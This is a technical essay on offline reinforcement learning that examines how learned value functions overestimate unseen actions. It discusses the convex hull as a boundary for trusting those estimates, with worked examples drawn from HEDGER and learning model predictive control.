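# Convex hulls as a boundary for trusting learned value functions

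## Why learned values go wrong on actions the data lacks

Reinforcement learning is machine learning for sequences of decisions. At each step a program, called the agent, observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s′. For a walking robot, the state might be the joint angles and speeds, the action the motor torques, and the reward the distance covered. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, multiplying a reward one step ahead by γ, two steps ahead by γ², and so on.

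Many algorithms in the field learn a Q-function, or value function. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. With an accurate Q-function control becomes easy, since the agent can simply take the action with the highest value. To learn one, the algorithm goes through recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′), computes for each the target

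r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy takes in s′,

and moves Q(s, a) towards that target. This update is a Bellman backup. Its target contains an estimate from the very function under training, and the name for that practice is bootstrapping.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try out actions itself. The policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. The aim is to improve on the behaviour policy, not merely copy it (*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this is useful in robotics, healthcare and driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous but old records often already exist.

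To improve on the behaviour policy, a new policy must do things the behaviour policy did not usually do. An out-of-distribution (OOD) action is one that the dataset never or almost never contains in the given state. Training evaluates the Q-function only at states in the data, because both s and s′ come from recorded transitions. But a′ comes from the new policy, so it can be any action. If it is OOD, no recorded outcome directly constrains the value that the Q-function returns.

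Even if these errors average zero, maximising over the estimates favours actions whose values are too high. Suppose ten unseen actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The highest estimate is then +1 in all but one case in 1,024, and a policy that maximises the estimates will take an action with that estimate. An online agent would try it, gain nothing and revise the estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) point out in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that offline learning gets no new data to correct the mistake. The overestimate enters the target for the preceding state and action, which are in the data, and then spreads to the values of earlier states and actions.

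"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" shows how severe this problem can be with neural networks. Its experiments trained DDPG, which uses one network for the policy and another for the Q-function, on fixed data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One dataset held a million transitions from an agent that acted with heavy random noise to cover many states and actions. Another came from a trained expert. In a third setup, two agents learned side by side from the same transitions, but only one acted. The agent that did not act performed far worse than the other in every trial. On the expert data, the learner soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

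More data of the same kind does not obviously help. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment from *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) in which returns rose and then fell sharply as training went on. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, though they should have eased ordinary overfitting.

### A one-state example

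A problem with a single state shows the whole mechanism. Let an action be any number from 0 to 2. Action 0 ends the episode, action 1 leads back to the same state, and every reward is zero, so the true value of every action is zero. The dataset contains only actions 0 and 1. The Q-function has one adjustable number, w:

Q(a) = w · a.

The correct answer is w = 0. Start at w = 1 and run the backups.

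For action 0 the target is 0 and the prediction is w · 0 = 0, so there is nothing to correct. For action 1 the prediction is w and the target is 0 + γ · Q(a′) = γ · w · a′. If each backup fits its target exactly, then

new w = γ · a′ · w.

While w is positive, the largest available action, a′ = 2, has the highest estimated value. At a discount of 0.9, each backup therefore multiplies w by 1.8, and ten backups multiply it by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Q(1) is then about 357, even though action 1 is in the dataset and its true value is zero. Nothing in the data contradicts the estimate, because the estimate matches its equally inflated target at every step.

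If the policy picks a′ = 1 instead, with the same data, function and rewards, each backup multiplies w by 0.9. After ten backups, w is about 0.35 of its starting value, and it keeps shrinking toward zero.

The error reinforces itself only when it is an overestimate. If w starts at −1 instead, the highest-valued action is a′ = 0, so the target is 0 and one backup removes the error.

The example is a variant of one by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) works through the original, in which two states have the values w and 2w, all rewards are zero, and training updates only the first state. There, w moves away from zero whenever the discount exceeds 1/2. The "deadly triad" consists of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning (learning about one policy from data that another produced). In the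 one-state problem, function approximation makes the two actions share the weight w, so an increase in the value of action 1 also raises the value of action 2. A lookup table with a separate entry for each action would leave Q(2) at its initial value, which is wrong but stable.

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that the two-state example converges if it is given one more learnable parameter, an offset. The offset would not fix the one-state version under exact fitting, because action 0 is in the data and forces the offset to be zero. The researchers also tested real networks by running variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games, and the values did not grow without bound in any run. But under plain Q-learning, 61% of the runs produced values above 100, the highest possible true value, and estimates frequently passed a million before coming down. Those agents kept playing while they learned,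 which an offline agent cannot do, so the result is only limited reassurance about offline learning.

### The convex hull and the test for membership

In the one-state problem the recorded actions are 0 and 1, and any a′ between them gives a factor of at most 0.9. That interval is the convex hull of the recorded actions. In general the convex hull of a set of data points x₁, …, xₙ is the set of all their weighted averages,

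λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1.

The convex hull of a set of numbers on a line is the interval from the smallest to the largest. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) defines interpolation as prediction at points inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction at points outside it, generalising the one-dimensional sense of these terms.

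Suppose a machine has two motors and four recorded actions: (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1). Their convex hull is the triangle with corners at the first three. The fourth lies inside and doesn't change the hull, since it equals half of (0, 0) plus a quarter each of (4, 0) and (0, 4). The unseen action (2, 1) is also inside, with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on the three corners. The action (3, 2) is outside because its coordinates add up to 5, while those of every recorded action, and so of any weighted average of them, add up to 4 or less.

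With many dimensions nobody can draw the triangle, but a computer can still run the check. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, state it as a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Given a query point z, look for weights λ that

minimise 0, subject to λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ = z, λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1, and every λᵢ ≥ 0.

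The objective is a constant because only feasibility matters. The point z is in the hull exactly when some set of weights satisfies the constraints. This test takes polynomial time, whereas listing the faces of the hull is far harder. The programme as printed in their paper omits the condition λᵢ ≥ 0, which the test needs. Without it, (3, 2) would wrongly pass, with weights −1/4, 3/4 and 1/2.

The hull was safe in the one-state problem because Q was linear. A linear function's value at a weighted average of data points is the same weighted average of its values at those points, so inside the hull it can never exceed the highest value at a recorded action. Neural networks don't guarantee this, so the case for using the hull with them rests on the claim by Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, that deep Q-functions interpolate well.

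In the one-state problem, the danger starts slightly beyond the edge of the hull. The value of w still shrinks as long as the factor γ · a′ is below 1, which means a′ must be below 1/γ. At a discount of 0.9, that limit is about 1.11, which leaves a margin of about 0.11 beyond the hull. At a discount of 0.99, the margin is about 0.01.

### Support, hull and points near the data

Discussions of offline learning use three easily confused sets of "safe" actions. The support is the set of actions to which the behaviour policy gives positive probability in a state, or in practice a probability above some small threshold. It is a property of the policy that made the data, so someone who has only the data must estimate it. The hull and the set of points near the data depend only on the recorded points. The latter set contains every action within a chosen distance of some recorded one.

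Suppose a car approaches an obstacle and the behaviour policy always swerves, drawing its steering value uniformly from the ranges −1.2 to −0.8 and 0.8 to 1.2. The dataset contains four draws: −1.0, −0.9, 0.82 and 1.0.

| Steering value | In the support | In the hull | Within 0.05 of a recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight ahead) | no | yes | no |
| 0.78 | no | yes | yes |
| 1.03 | yes | no | yes |
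| 1.15 | yes | no | no |

Driving straight into the obstacle is a weighted average of swerving left and swerving right, so it lies in the convex hull, although it is 0.82 away from the nearest recorded action. Collecting more data will not remove it from the hull. As samples accumulate, the hull of the data approaches the hull of the support, which includes the gap between the two swerves. The set of points near the data instead approaches the support itself. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for a fixed state in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, with a sample requirement that grows exponentially in the number of action dimensions.

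Barbiero and colleagues similarly warned that, in machine learning generally, a model may well predict better just outside the hull but close to known data than inside it where data is sparse. They still expected extrapolation to be harder than interpolation in most practical cases.

When states are continuous, a dataset rarely contains the same state twice, so the hull of the actions recorded in one state is usually a single point. Li and colleagues therefore take the hull of whole state-action pairs, as do Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025) in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*. This makes the hull large enough to be useful, but an action in one state can then fall inside the hull because of pairs recorded in other states.

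### The usual remedies, and the complaint about them

Most offline algorithms do not use convex hulls. Li et al. and Yao et al. group the standard remedies into the same three families.

Policy constraints keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, so the backup seldom uses an unfamiliar a′. In the general form that Levine and colleagues give, the policy maximises the expected Q-value subject to a limit on some measure of its divergence from the behaviour policy. BCQ, from Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data, allows small adjustments to them, and picks the result with the highest Q-value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for finite problems with deterministic transitions, this kind of restriction can eliminate extrapolation error, and the resulting policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the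 data. BEAR, from Kumar and colleagues, only requires the policy to stay within the behaviour policy's support.

Value penalties act on the Q-function instead. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the best-known example, lowers the values of actions the new policy favours and raises those of recorded actions, so that unseen actions no longer look attractive.

In-sample learning avoids the problem by never evaluating unseen actions during value training. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) builds its targets only from recorded actions, then trains a policy to imitate those actions, with more weight on the better ones.

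All three have been criticized as too cautious. If good actions are rare in the data, a policy that must resemble the data cannot be very good, and an algorithm that ignores everything between and around the recorded actions discards whatever the network has correctly inferred there. Yao and colleagues call this the over-constraint issue. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise criticizes policy constraints in particular as too strict to reach optimal policies.

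Mao and colleagues try to make the complaint precise. If the new policy differs from the behaviour policy by at most √ε in total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of actions), its expected return can exceed the behaviour policy's by at most 2R√ε/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward. This bound is correct but weaker than it looks. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, it permits a gain of 200√ε, but no policy can have a return above 10, so the bound restricts the gain only when the two policies differ by less than 0.05.

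An experiment by Li and colleagues is more persuasive. In AntMaze, a benchmark in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze, they deleted the data from two small areas on the critical paths. Three leading offline methods then failed badly, although recorded trajectories ran close to both gaps. However, everyone quoted here who makes this complaint was also proposing a new algorithm to address it.

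A less cautious method has to let some unseen actions into the backup without restarting the runaway growth of the one-state example. *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the observation that nearby unseen actions can help, but bootstrapping may amplify the errors made on them. The convex hull is one candidate for the boundary between actions to allow and actions to exclude. Whether it is a good one depends on how accurate a learned Q-function is inside the hull and slightly beyond it, what can be proved about that accuracy and under which assumptions, and whether policies that use the additional actions earn higher returns.

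## The hull test in HEDGER, an early reinforcement learning system

Researchers knew about runaway value estimates long before offline learning became a separate field. In the mid-1990s, Boyan and Moore studied value iteration in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Value iteration repeats the Bellman backup over a set of states until the values stop changing. They replaced the usual lookup table with a function fitted to a sample of states, and refitted it after every round of backups.

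In one of Boyan and Moore's tests, a point moves around the unit square in steps of length 0.05, each costing 0.5, until it reaches the upper right-hand corner. Values are future costs, so lower is better. The true cost from position (x, y) is 20 − 10x − 10y, a plane that a quadratic function can represent exactly, but value iteration with quadratic regression still diverged. The early rounds produce a surface that is level over most of the square and drops to zero near the goal, and a quadratic fitted to that surface is too low at the opposite corner. The next backups then underestimate the cost of moving towards that corner, the error grows, and the resulting policy heads away from the goal. Linear regression fits the intermediate surfaces worse, but it reached the right answer after more than 500 rounds, which Boyan and Moore attributed to luck.

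Locally weighted regression, a more flexible method, diverged when the square included two "puddles" with a penalty for entering them, although it could fit the true values almost perfectly. A neural network diverged on a task in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another.

In the failure on the square, the fit itself produced the errors and the backups enlarged them. Extrapolation does not explain the failure, because the sampled states were scattered at random over the square and most of the points that the backups looked up were inside their convex hull. Boyan and Moore's remedy, Grow-Support, starts from the goal and adds a state to the training set only after a simulated run from that state has reached the goal at about the predicted cost. It extrapolates freely but checks every result in simulation, which an offline learner cannot do because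 it has no simulator.

### Averagers

Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, restricted the function instead. He proved that a wide class of methods converges with approximators such as k-nearest-neighbour, which predicts the average value of the k closest stored points. Smart (2002), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots*, gives the general form of these "averagers":

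prediction at x = c + β₁v₁ + … + βₙvₙ,

where v₁, …, vₙ are the stored values and c is a fixed offset. For the proof to work, the weights βᵢ must be non-negative, add up to at most 1, and depend only on where the points are, never on the values stored there.

If two sets of stored values differ by at most D at every stored point, their predictions at any x also differ by at most D, because the offset cancels and leaves a weighted average of the stored differences. Since no action's value differs by more than D, neither does the highest value. The backup multiplies both results by γ and adds the same reward to each, so after one round the two sets differ by at most γD. At a discount of 0.9, ten rounds shrink any gap to 35% of its size or less. Further rounds shrink it towards zero, so every initial set of values leads to the same final values. In the one-state problem, for instance, a nearest-neighbour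 rule would give the unseen action 2 the value of action 1, and the estimate would shrink by a tenth at each backup.

In Smart's summary of Gordon's condition, the predictions at each x must differ by no more than the two target functions differ at that x. This is stricter than the proof requires. The proof needs only that the largest difference between the predictions be no greater than the largest difference between the targets. An average can break the stricter condition, since the targets may agree at x and disagree at its neighbours.

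Stable values can still be wrong. Gordon showed that the approximate algorithm for one environment is an exact algorithm for a different one. In the second environment, the weights act as probabilities, so wherever an action leads, the agent then jumps to stored point i with probability βᵢ. The size of the resulting error depends on how well the averager fits. If it would be off by at most ε when given the true values at the stored points, its final predictions are off by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε at a discount of 0.9. Gordon's *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning* (1995) added convergence results for two algorithms that approximate the Q-function.

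The averaging that provides this stability also flattens slopes. With a zero offset, an averager cannot predict above its highest stored value, even where values in the data rise steadily towards the edge. A fitted line can follow the rise, but it needs a rule limiting where its predictions are used.

### Errors of a linear fit inside and outside the hull

Suppose the true value function and the fitted one are both linear, possibly with a constant term. Their difference, the error e, is then linear too. Write a query point z as a combination of data points, z = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, with weights that sum to 1. By linearity,

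e(z) = λ₁e(x₁) + … + λₙe(xₙ),

and so |e(z)| is at most (|λ₁| + … + |λₙ|) times the largest error on the data.

If z is inside the hull, the weights can all be chosen to be non-negative, so their absolute values also sum to 1 and the error at z is no larger than the worst error on the data. If z is outside the hull, at least one weight must be negative, so the positive weights add up to more than 1 and the bound grows with their sum.

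With two data points, a = 0 and a = 1, the weights at any a are 1 − a and a. If the errors at these points are −0.1 and +0.1, the error at a is 0.2a − 0.1, which is zero halfway between the points, 0.3 at a = 2 and 0.9 at a = 5. The error changes continuously across the boundary, reaching only 0.12 at a = 1.1. For a linear function, the amplification factor is 1 within the hull and increases steadily with distance outside it.

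Sometimes no weighted combination of the recorded points equals z. For example, if a controller always steers by 0.3 times the angle to its target, every recorded pair of angle and steering command lies on one line. No combination of these pairs gives a different command at the same angle, so the data do not constrain the error for that command.

The derivation fails for curved functions. Suppose the true value is 4a(1 − a), which is zero at a = 0 and a = 1. A straight line through those two data points has no error at either, but it is wrong by 1 at a = 0.5, in the middle of the hull. For a function of one variable whose second derivative is at most M in absolute value, linear interpolation across a gap of length L can be wrong by up to ML²/8. Halving the gap between data points cuts this limit to a quarter, but a query inside the hull of distant points can still have a large error.

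The derivation also does not cover repeated backups, even when every function involved is linear. For example, suppose there are four states at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 on a line, with one action each and no rewards, so all true values are zero. The process moves from −0.5 to −1 and from 0.5 to 1, and stays put at the two ends. Every backup therefore uses only states in the data. If the values are fitted with a line of slope w, starting from w = 1 and with a discount of 0.9, the first targets are −0.9, −0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the least-squares line through them has slope 1.08. Each further round multiplies the slope by 1.08, so after a hundred rounds it is about 2,200.

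The problem comes from the fit, because the line passes through 1.08 at the rightmost state, where the target was 0.9. Least squares is not an averager, even inside the hull, and its prediction at that state puts a weight of −0.15 on the target at the opposite end. The derivation compares the error at z with the fitted function's errors on the data, which can be larger than the errors in the targets. In the one-state problem, the function matched its targets exactly, so the two sets of errors were equal.

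### HEDGER's test

Smart and Kaelbling (2000) introduced an algorithm in *Practical Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Spaces* that was meant to approximate value functions safely from small amounts of data, and tested it on a simulated task and a real robot. Smart's thesis describes the algorithm, HEDGER, more fully. HEDGER stores every state-action pair it has encountered, along with a Q-value. To estimate the Q-value at a query point, it finds the k nearest stored pairs, fits a linear function to them with closer pairs weighted more heavily, and evaluates the function at that point. This method, locally weighted regression, had previously diverged for Boyan and Moore.

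HEDGER's main addition is a check for what statisticians call hidden extrapolation, meaning that a regression answers a query outside the region its data cover. Smart took the check from the statistician Cook, who named the region the "independent variable hull". Let X be the matrix whose rows are the k points, each with a 1 appended for the constant term. The query x, also with a 1 appended, passes if

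xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x ≤ maxᵢ vᵢᵢ,

where vᵢᵢ is the value of the left-hand expression at data point i. Statisticians call this expression leverage. It measures how far x is from the centre of the data, relative to their spread in each direction. It also equals the sum of the squared weights that an ordinary regression would place on its targets, so high leverage warns that errors in the targets may be amplified.

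Despite its name, this region is an ellipsoid, not the convex hull of the data. With a single input, it is an interval centred on the mean. For data at 0, 1 and 5, the mean is 2 and the farthest point is 3 away, so the test accepts everything from −1 to 5, while the convex hull runs from 0 to 5. In the two-motor example, the action (3, 2) lies outside the triangle of recorded actions but passes the test because its leverage is about 0.85, below the maximum of 0.95 in the data. The ellipsoid is convex and contains every data point, so it contains their convex hull, and the test can differ from an exact hull test only by accepting extra points.

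Smart chose the ellipsoid to save computation. Constructing an exact hull takes time roughly proportional to the number of points raised to the power of half the dimension, while checking a query against a finished ellipsoid takes time proportional to the square of the dimension. He did not consider the linear-programme test, though it would be slower per query than the ellipsoid check.

He recognised that neither an ellipsoid nor a convex hull excludes a gap in the data, such as the middle of a letter C. HEDGER deals with this partly by using only the k nearest points. A further refinement ignores any point whose weight in the regression, e^(−(d/h)²) at distance d, falls below a threshold, where the width h sets how quickly influence fades. A query in the middle of a large C then has too few usable neighbours, so HEDGER does not make a prediction. In effect, the refined version requires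 a query to be both surrounded by data and near them.

When a query fails, HEDGER returns a default value that effectively means "don't know". A fixed default is risky because the search for the best action compares it with real predictions. If the default is 0 and every familiar action has a negative value, the unfamiliar actions look best. A later variant instead uses an averager, which returns a locally weighted average of the stored values and so needs no arbitrary constant.

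HEDGER also rejects predictions that are impossible given the rewards seen so far. If the largest reward is R and the discount factor is γ, no true value can exceed R/(1 − γ), and the smallest reward gives a similar lower limit. Unlike the ellipsoid, this range check would stop the growth in the four-state example, where both limits are zero. In other tasks, the limits can be very loose. Smart's main test used a discount factor of 0.99 and a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the upper limit was 100 although no true value was above 1.

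### What the experiments measured

That test was mountain-car, a version of the underpowered-car task. HEDGER began with ten trajectories from people driving the simulated car, then learned from its own driving. Smart tested all 32 on/off combinations of five features and compared average results with and without each feature. The combinations with the hull check earned more reward, reached the goal in fewer steps and succeeded more often, all at the 95% confidence level. But the switch labelled as the hull check also turned the range check on and off. The experiment therefore shows that the two checks together helped, but not how much the ellipsoid contributed.

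After 500 training runs, the full system reached the goal from 95.3% of starting points, compared with 92.6% for locally weighted averaging alone, a difference within the margin of error. The full system learned faster, though, and was clearly ahead for roughly the first dozen runs. At the start of training, 65% of its queries passed the checks and received a regression estimate. That share later rose above 95%, and averaging handled the rest.

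One of the robot experiments comes closer to offline learning. A simple program drove a robot down a corridor while HEDGER learned from the data without controlling it, and Smart periodically tested the learned policy. The program needed about 110 steps on average and 92 at best. After five training runs, HEDGER's policy averaged fewer steps than the program's best run, and after 30 the difference was statistically significant. When HEDGER took over the driving and began to explore, its performance dropped temporarily. Smart kept every feature on, so the result does not show how much the hull check contributed. He varied the program's steering gain at random between 0.1 and 0.5 from run to run. With a single gain, each angle would have come with only one steering command, and HEDGER would have had little basis for estimating the value of any other command.

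## Linear control, where averaging recorded actions is provably safe

HEDGER used a hull to decide when to trust a regression, and Smart could only test by experiment whether that helped. For one class of problems in control engineering, using a hull of recorded states is provably safe. Ugo Rosolia and Francesco Borrelli of the University of California, Berkeley, developed the method, called learning model predictive control (LMPC), from 2016 on for tasks that a machine repeats, such as laps of a race track.

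Ordinary model predictive control uses a model of the system to plan N steps ahead, carries out the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Because the plan covers only N steps, it can end in a state where failure is unavoidable, such as a car moving too fast to stop before a wall. The plan is therefore usually required to end in a control invariant set, where every state has an allowed action that keeps the system in the set. The planner also adds an estimate of the remaining cost from the plan's final state. This estimate is a value function with the sign reversed, since control engineers minimise costs instead of maximising rewards.

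LMPC builds both the set and the estimate from past runs. Every run starts from the same state and ends at a goal where the system can rest. The controller stores each state of every successful run, along with the total cost from that state to the end of the run. These totals contain only recorded costs, so there is no bootstrapping.

Two early papers with nearly the same title use different safe sets. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, use only the recorded states themselves. Each is safe even in a nonlinear system, because the recorded actions lead from it to the goal. But the planner must then pick its end point from a growing list of isolated points, which makes for a slow optimisation problem. Rosolia and Borrelli (2017), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, replace the list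 with its convex hull, for linear systems only. Their value function is the cheapest weighted average of recorded costs,

P(x) = the minimum of λ₁J₁ + … + λₙJₙ, subject to λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ = x, λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1, and every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where Jᵢ is the recorded cost of getting from the stored state xᵢ to the goal.

### The proof

The proof makes three assumptions. The next state is a linear function of the state and action, x′ = Ax + Bu. The allowed states form a convex set, and so do the allowed actions. The cost of a step, h(x, u), is convex, so the cost at a weighted average of state-action pairs is never more than the same weighted average of their costs.

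Take any state x in the hull, with x = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ. At xᵢ the recorded action was uᵢ, and it led to xᵢ′. Now average the recorded actions with the same weights:

ū = λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ.

This action is allowed, because the allowed actions form a convex set. By linearity it leads to

Ax + Bū = λ₁(Ax₁ + Bu₁) + … + λₙ(Axₙ + Buₙ) = λ₁x₁′ + … + λₙxₙ′.

Each xᵢ′ is also a stored state, so the new state is in the hull too. It is allowed because the allowed states form a convex set. The same weights then work for every later step. The recorded runs all approach the goal, so their average does too.

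By convexity, the cost at each step is at most the weighted average of the recorded costs. Summed over the steps, the true cost of following the averaged actions is therefore at most λ₁J₁ + … + λₙJₙ, which equals P(x) when the weights are chosen to minimize it.

The planner's guarantees follow from this. After carrying out the first action of a plan, the controller can always complete the remainder with one averaged action, so it never runs out of allowed plans. The new plan's total is also lower than the old one's by at least the cost just paid, and Rosolia and Borrelli conclude that no run costs more than the one before. (The 2017 proof describes the averaged cost at the new state as a lower bound on P. It is an upper bound, because P is the minimum over all valid weights, and an upper bound is what the argument needs.)

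LMPC requires A and B for planning, but computing ū requires only the recorded data. In a linear system, an offline learner without a model could therefore take the averaged actions and have the same guarantee. The argument also applies to any state-action pair that is a weighted average of recorded pairs. These pairs form the convex hull that Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues use with neural networks.

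### A worked example

Let the state be a single number x, and let the action u change it to x′ = x + u. The goal is 0, and each step has cost x² + u². One recorded run goes from 4 to 0 in one step with the action −4, for a cost of 16 + 16 = 32. Another goes from 2 to 0 with the action −2, for a cost of 4 + 4 = 8.

The state 3 is halfway between 4 and 2, so its interpolated cost is (32 + 8)/2 = 20. The averaged action is −3, which leads to 0 and costs 9 + 9 = 18. The optimal policy, which multiplies the state by about −0.618 to get the action, costs about 14.6 from 3.

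Interpolation therefore overestimates the cost and so underestimates the value. Errors in this direction are harmless because runaway growth starts from overestimated values, and under the three assumptions interpolation never overestimates the value of a state in the hull.

Planning improves on the averaged action. From 3, a planner that looks one step ahead minimises 9 + u² + P(3 + u). Since P(x) = 4x between 0 and 2, it chooses u = −2, with a predicted total cost of 17. From 1, the best move that stays in the hull goes straight to 0, so the actual total cost is 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 15. If the controller stores this run and starts again from 3, it repeats the same moves, and the cost stays at 15 however many times it runs. A two-step planner would find that going from 1 to 0 through 1/3 reduces the cost of that part from 2 to about 1.67. Rosolia and Borrelli's optimality theorem therefore requires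 a horizon of more than one step.

Their 2017 experiment has two state variables, position and velocity, and one action, the acceleration. The state variables must stay between −4 and 4 and the action between −1 and 1, and the cost is again the sum of the squares. A simpler method supplied the first run, which had a cost of 57.20. With a four-step horizon, LMPC reduced the cost to 49.93 on its first attempt and settled at 49.92 after eight. The version restricted to recorded points reached the same cost to seven decimal places, but it took two hours, while the version using the hull took 40 seconds.

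In Rosolia and Borrelli's results with a two-step horizon, the final path was up to 0.36 away from the optimal one, and its cost was up to 0.42% too high. This contradicts their statement that the controller found the global optimum in every test, whatever the horizon. The 2017 theorem relies on the proof from 2016, which has an extra condition that each state of the final run must lie in the interior of the set that the system can reach in one step from the previous state. With one action and two state variables, that set is a line segment in a plane and has no interior. Two actions are just enough to determine where a two-step plan ends, so fixing the end point leaves nothing to optimise.

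### The car and the tree

The car that always swerves around an obstacle shows what happens when the assumptions fail. Suppose the obstacle is a tree and the records contain two actions, steering left (−1) and steering right (+1), each with a cost of 10. Their average, 0, drives the car into the tree, with a cost of, say, 100.

The interpolated cost of driving straight on is 10. A straight line fitted to the two recorded costs also gives 10. The true cost is 100, so both estimates are 90 too low. The error bound for linear fits does not apply here because the true cost is not linear.

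The proof fails in this example even if the car's sideways motion is perfectly linear. The set of allowed states is not convex if the tree is a forbidden region, and the cost function is not convex if the car may hit the tree but receives a penalty.

Even a recorded crash would not correct P, because P takes the lowest average that produces a given point. Averaging the two swerves equally gives 10, which is lower than the crash's 100. In any case, LMPC stores only successful runs. An ordinary regression, by contrast, could respond to a crash in the data. The counterexample also matters for DOGE, the offline method of Li and colleagues, because its distance function ignores gaps in the data.

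The hull of even one successful run can include part of an obstacle. In a simulated task from the 2016 paper, a car has to get from (0, 0) to (54, 0) around an ellipse centred at (27, −1), which extends 8 units to either side and 6 units up and down. Every successful run contains both the start and the goal, so its hull contains their midpoint, (27, 0), which is inside the ellipse. Rosolia and Borrelli used only the recorded points for this task. The time to reach the goal fell from 39 steps to 21, 18, 17 and finally 16, and a separate solver that started from the final path confirmed that the path was locally optimal.

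One alternative is to divide the free space into convex pieces. *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky, 2026) constructs safe sets for linear systems whose allowed region is a union of polytopes (convex shapes with flat sides), and guarantees that the system satisfies the constraints at all times. For the car, the spaces to the left and right of the tree would be separate pieces. Dividing the space this way requires a map of the obstacles, which a dataset of successful swerves does not provide.

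### Other ways to break the proof

The cost can be non-convex even without obstacles. If each step costs 1 until the system reaches the goal, the interpolated cost halfway between the goal and a state four steps away is 2. But the averaged actions take four steps, because the average reaches the goal only when the slower run does. *Minimum Time Learning Model Predictive Control* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019) handles this by changing the safe set over time. At time t, the set contains only stored states from which a recorded run reached the goal within the time left to match the fastest run so far. Every average of these states can then also reach the goal in time, so no new run is slower than the fastest earlier one.

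A different problem arises with nonlinear dynamics, where averaging recorded actions can keep the system from ever reaching the goal. Suppose x′ = x² + u, with actions between −4 and 4 and the same cost x² + u². The records contain the action −4 taking the system from 2 to 0 and from −2 to 0, at a cost of 20 each time, and the action 0 keeping it at 0 at zero cost. At x = 1, halfway between 0 and 2, the interpolated cost is 10 and the averaged action is −2, which takes the system to 1 − 2 = −1. The averaged action there is also −2, so the system stays at −1 forever. The controller incurs a cost of 5 at every step, although it never leaves the hull and the interpolated cost remains 10. The action −1 would have taken the system from 1 to the goal at a total cost of 2.

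Random disturbances break the guarantee even when everything else is linear and convex. In the worked example, the hull runs from 0 to 4, so a small push to the left at 0 moves the system outside it. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) instead starts from larger sets in which a controller can keep the system despite any disturbance within the assumed limits. Because the system is linear, the hull of these sets has the same property. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) also replaces the plain hull with a robust convex safe set.

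The proof also depends on complete runs. If a recording stops early, its last state has no recorded successor and no known remaining cost. Offline reinforcement learning usually estimates that cost by bootstrapping.

### Nonlinear systems

Rosolia and Borrelli warned in 2016 that with nonlinear dynamics, a controller can still use the hull but generally loses the guarantees. Their 2019 paper gives a condition that restores the guarantees. For any state in the hull of some set of states, there must be an allowed action that leads into the hull of those states' successors. This action need not be the average of the recorded actions.

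The condition holds for a vehicle whose acceleration has less effect as it approaches top speed. An action a, between −1 and 1, changes the speed v by (1 − v²/v_max²) · a in each unit of time. Let the top speed be 2, and suppose that the recorded action was 1 both at speed 0, where it added 1, and at speed 2, where it added nothing. At speed 1, the averaged action, 1, would add 0.75, but staying in the hull of the successors requires the average effect, 0.5, which an action of about 0.67 achieves. Because the factor 1 − v²/v_max² is concave in v, the required action is always between −1 and 1.

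Rosolia and Borrelli could not prove the condition for a car racing around a bend, so they tested it on 100,000 random averages of stored states. All of them passed. From this they calculated, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, that a random average passes with a probability of at least 0.99986. This does not guarantee safety, because a planner optimises its end point instead of choosing it at random, and could select one in a small region where the condition fails.

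*Output-Lifted Learning Model Predictive Control* (Nair, Rosolia and Borrelli, 2020) averages short sequences of measured outputs instead of states. In some nonlinear systems, such a sequence is enough to reconstruct the state and the action. Moving the sequence forward by one step drops the oldest output and adds a new one, which is a linear operation, so the averaging argument works for the sequences. To translate the result back into states and actions, the method requires that each component of the reconstruction only rise or only fall along any straight line between two sequences. Every component of the average then lies between its recorded values. This is enough when the constraints are separate upper and lower limits on each variable, but not when the system must avoid an obstacle such as a tree.

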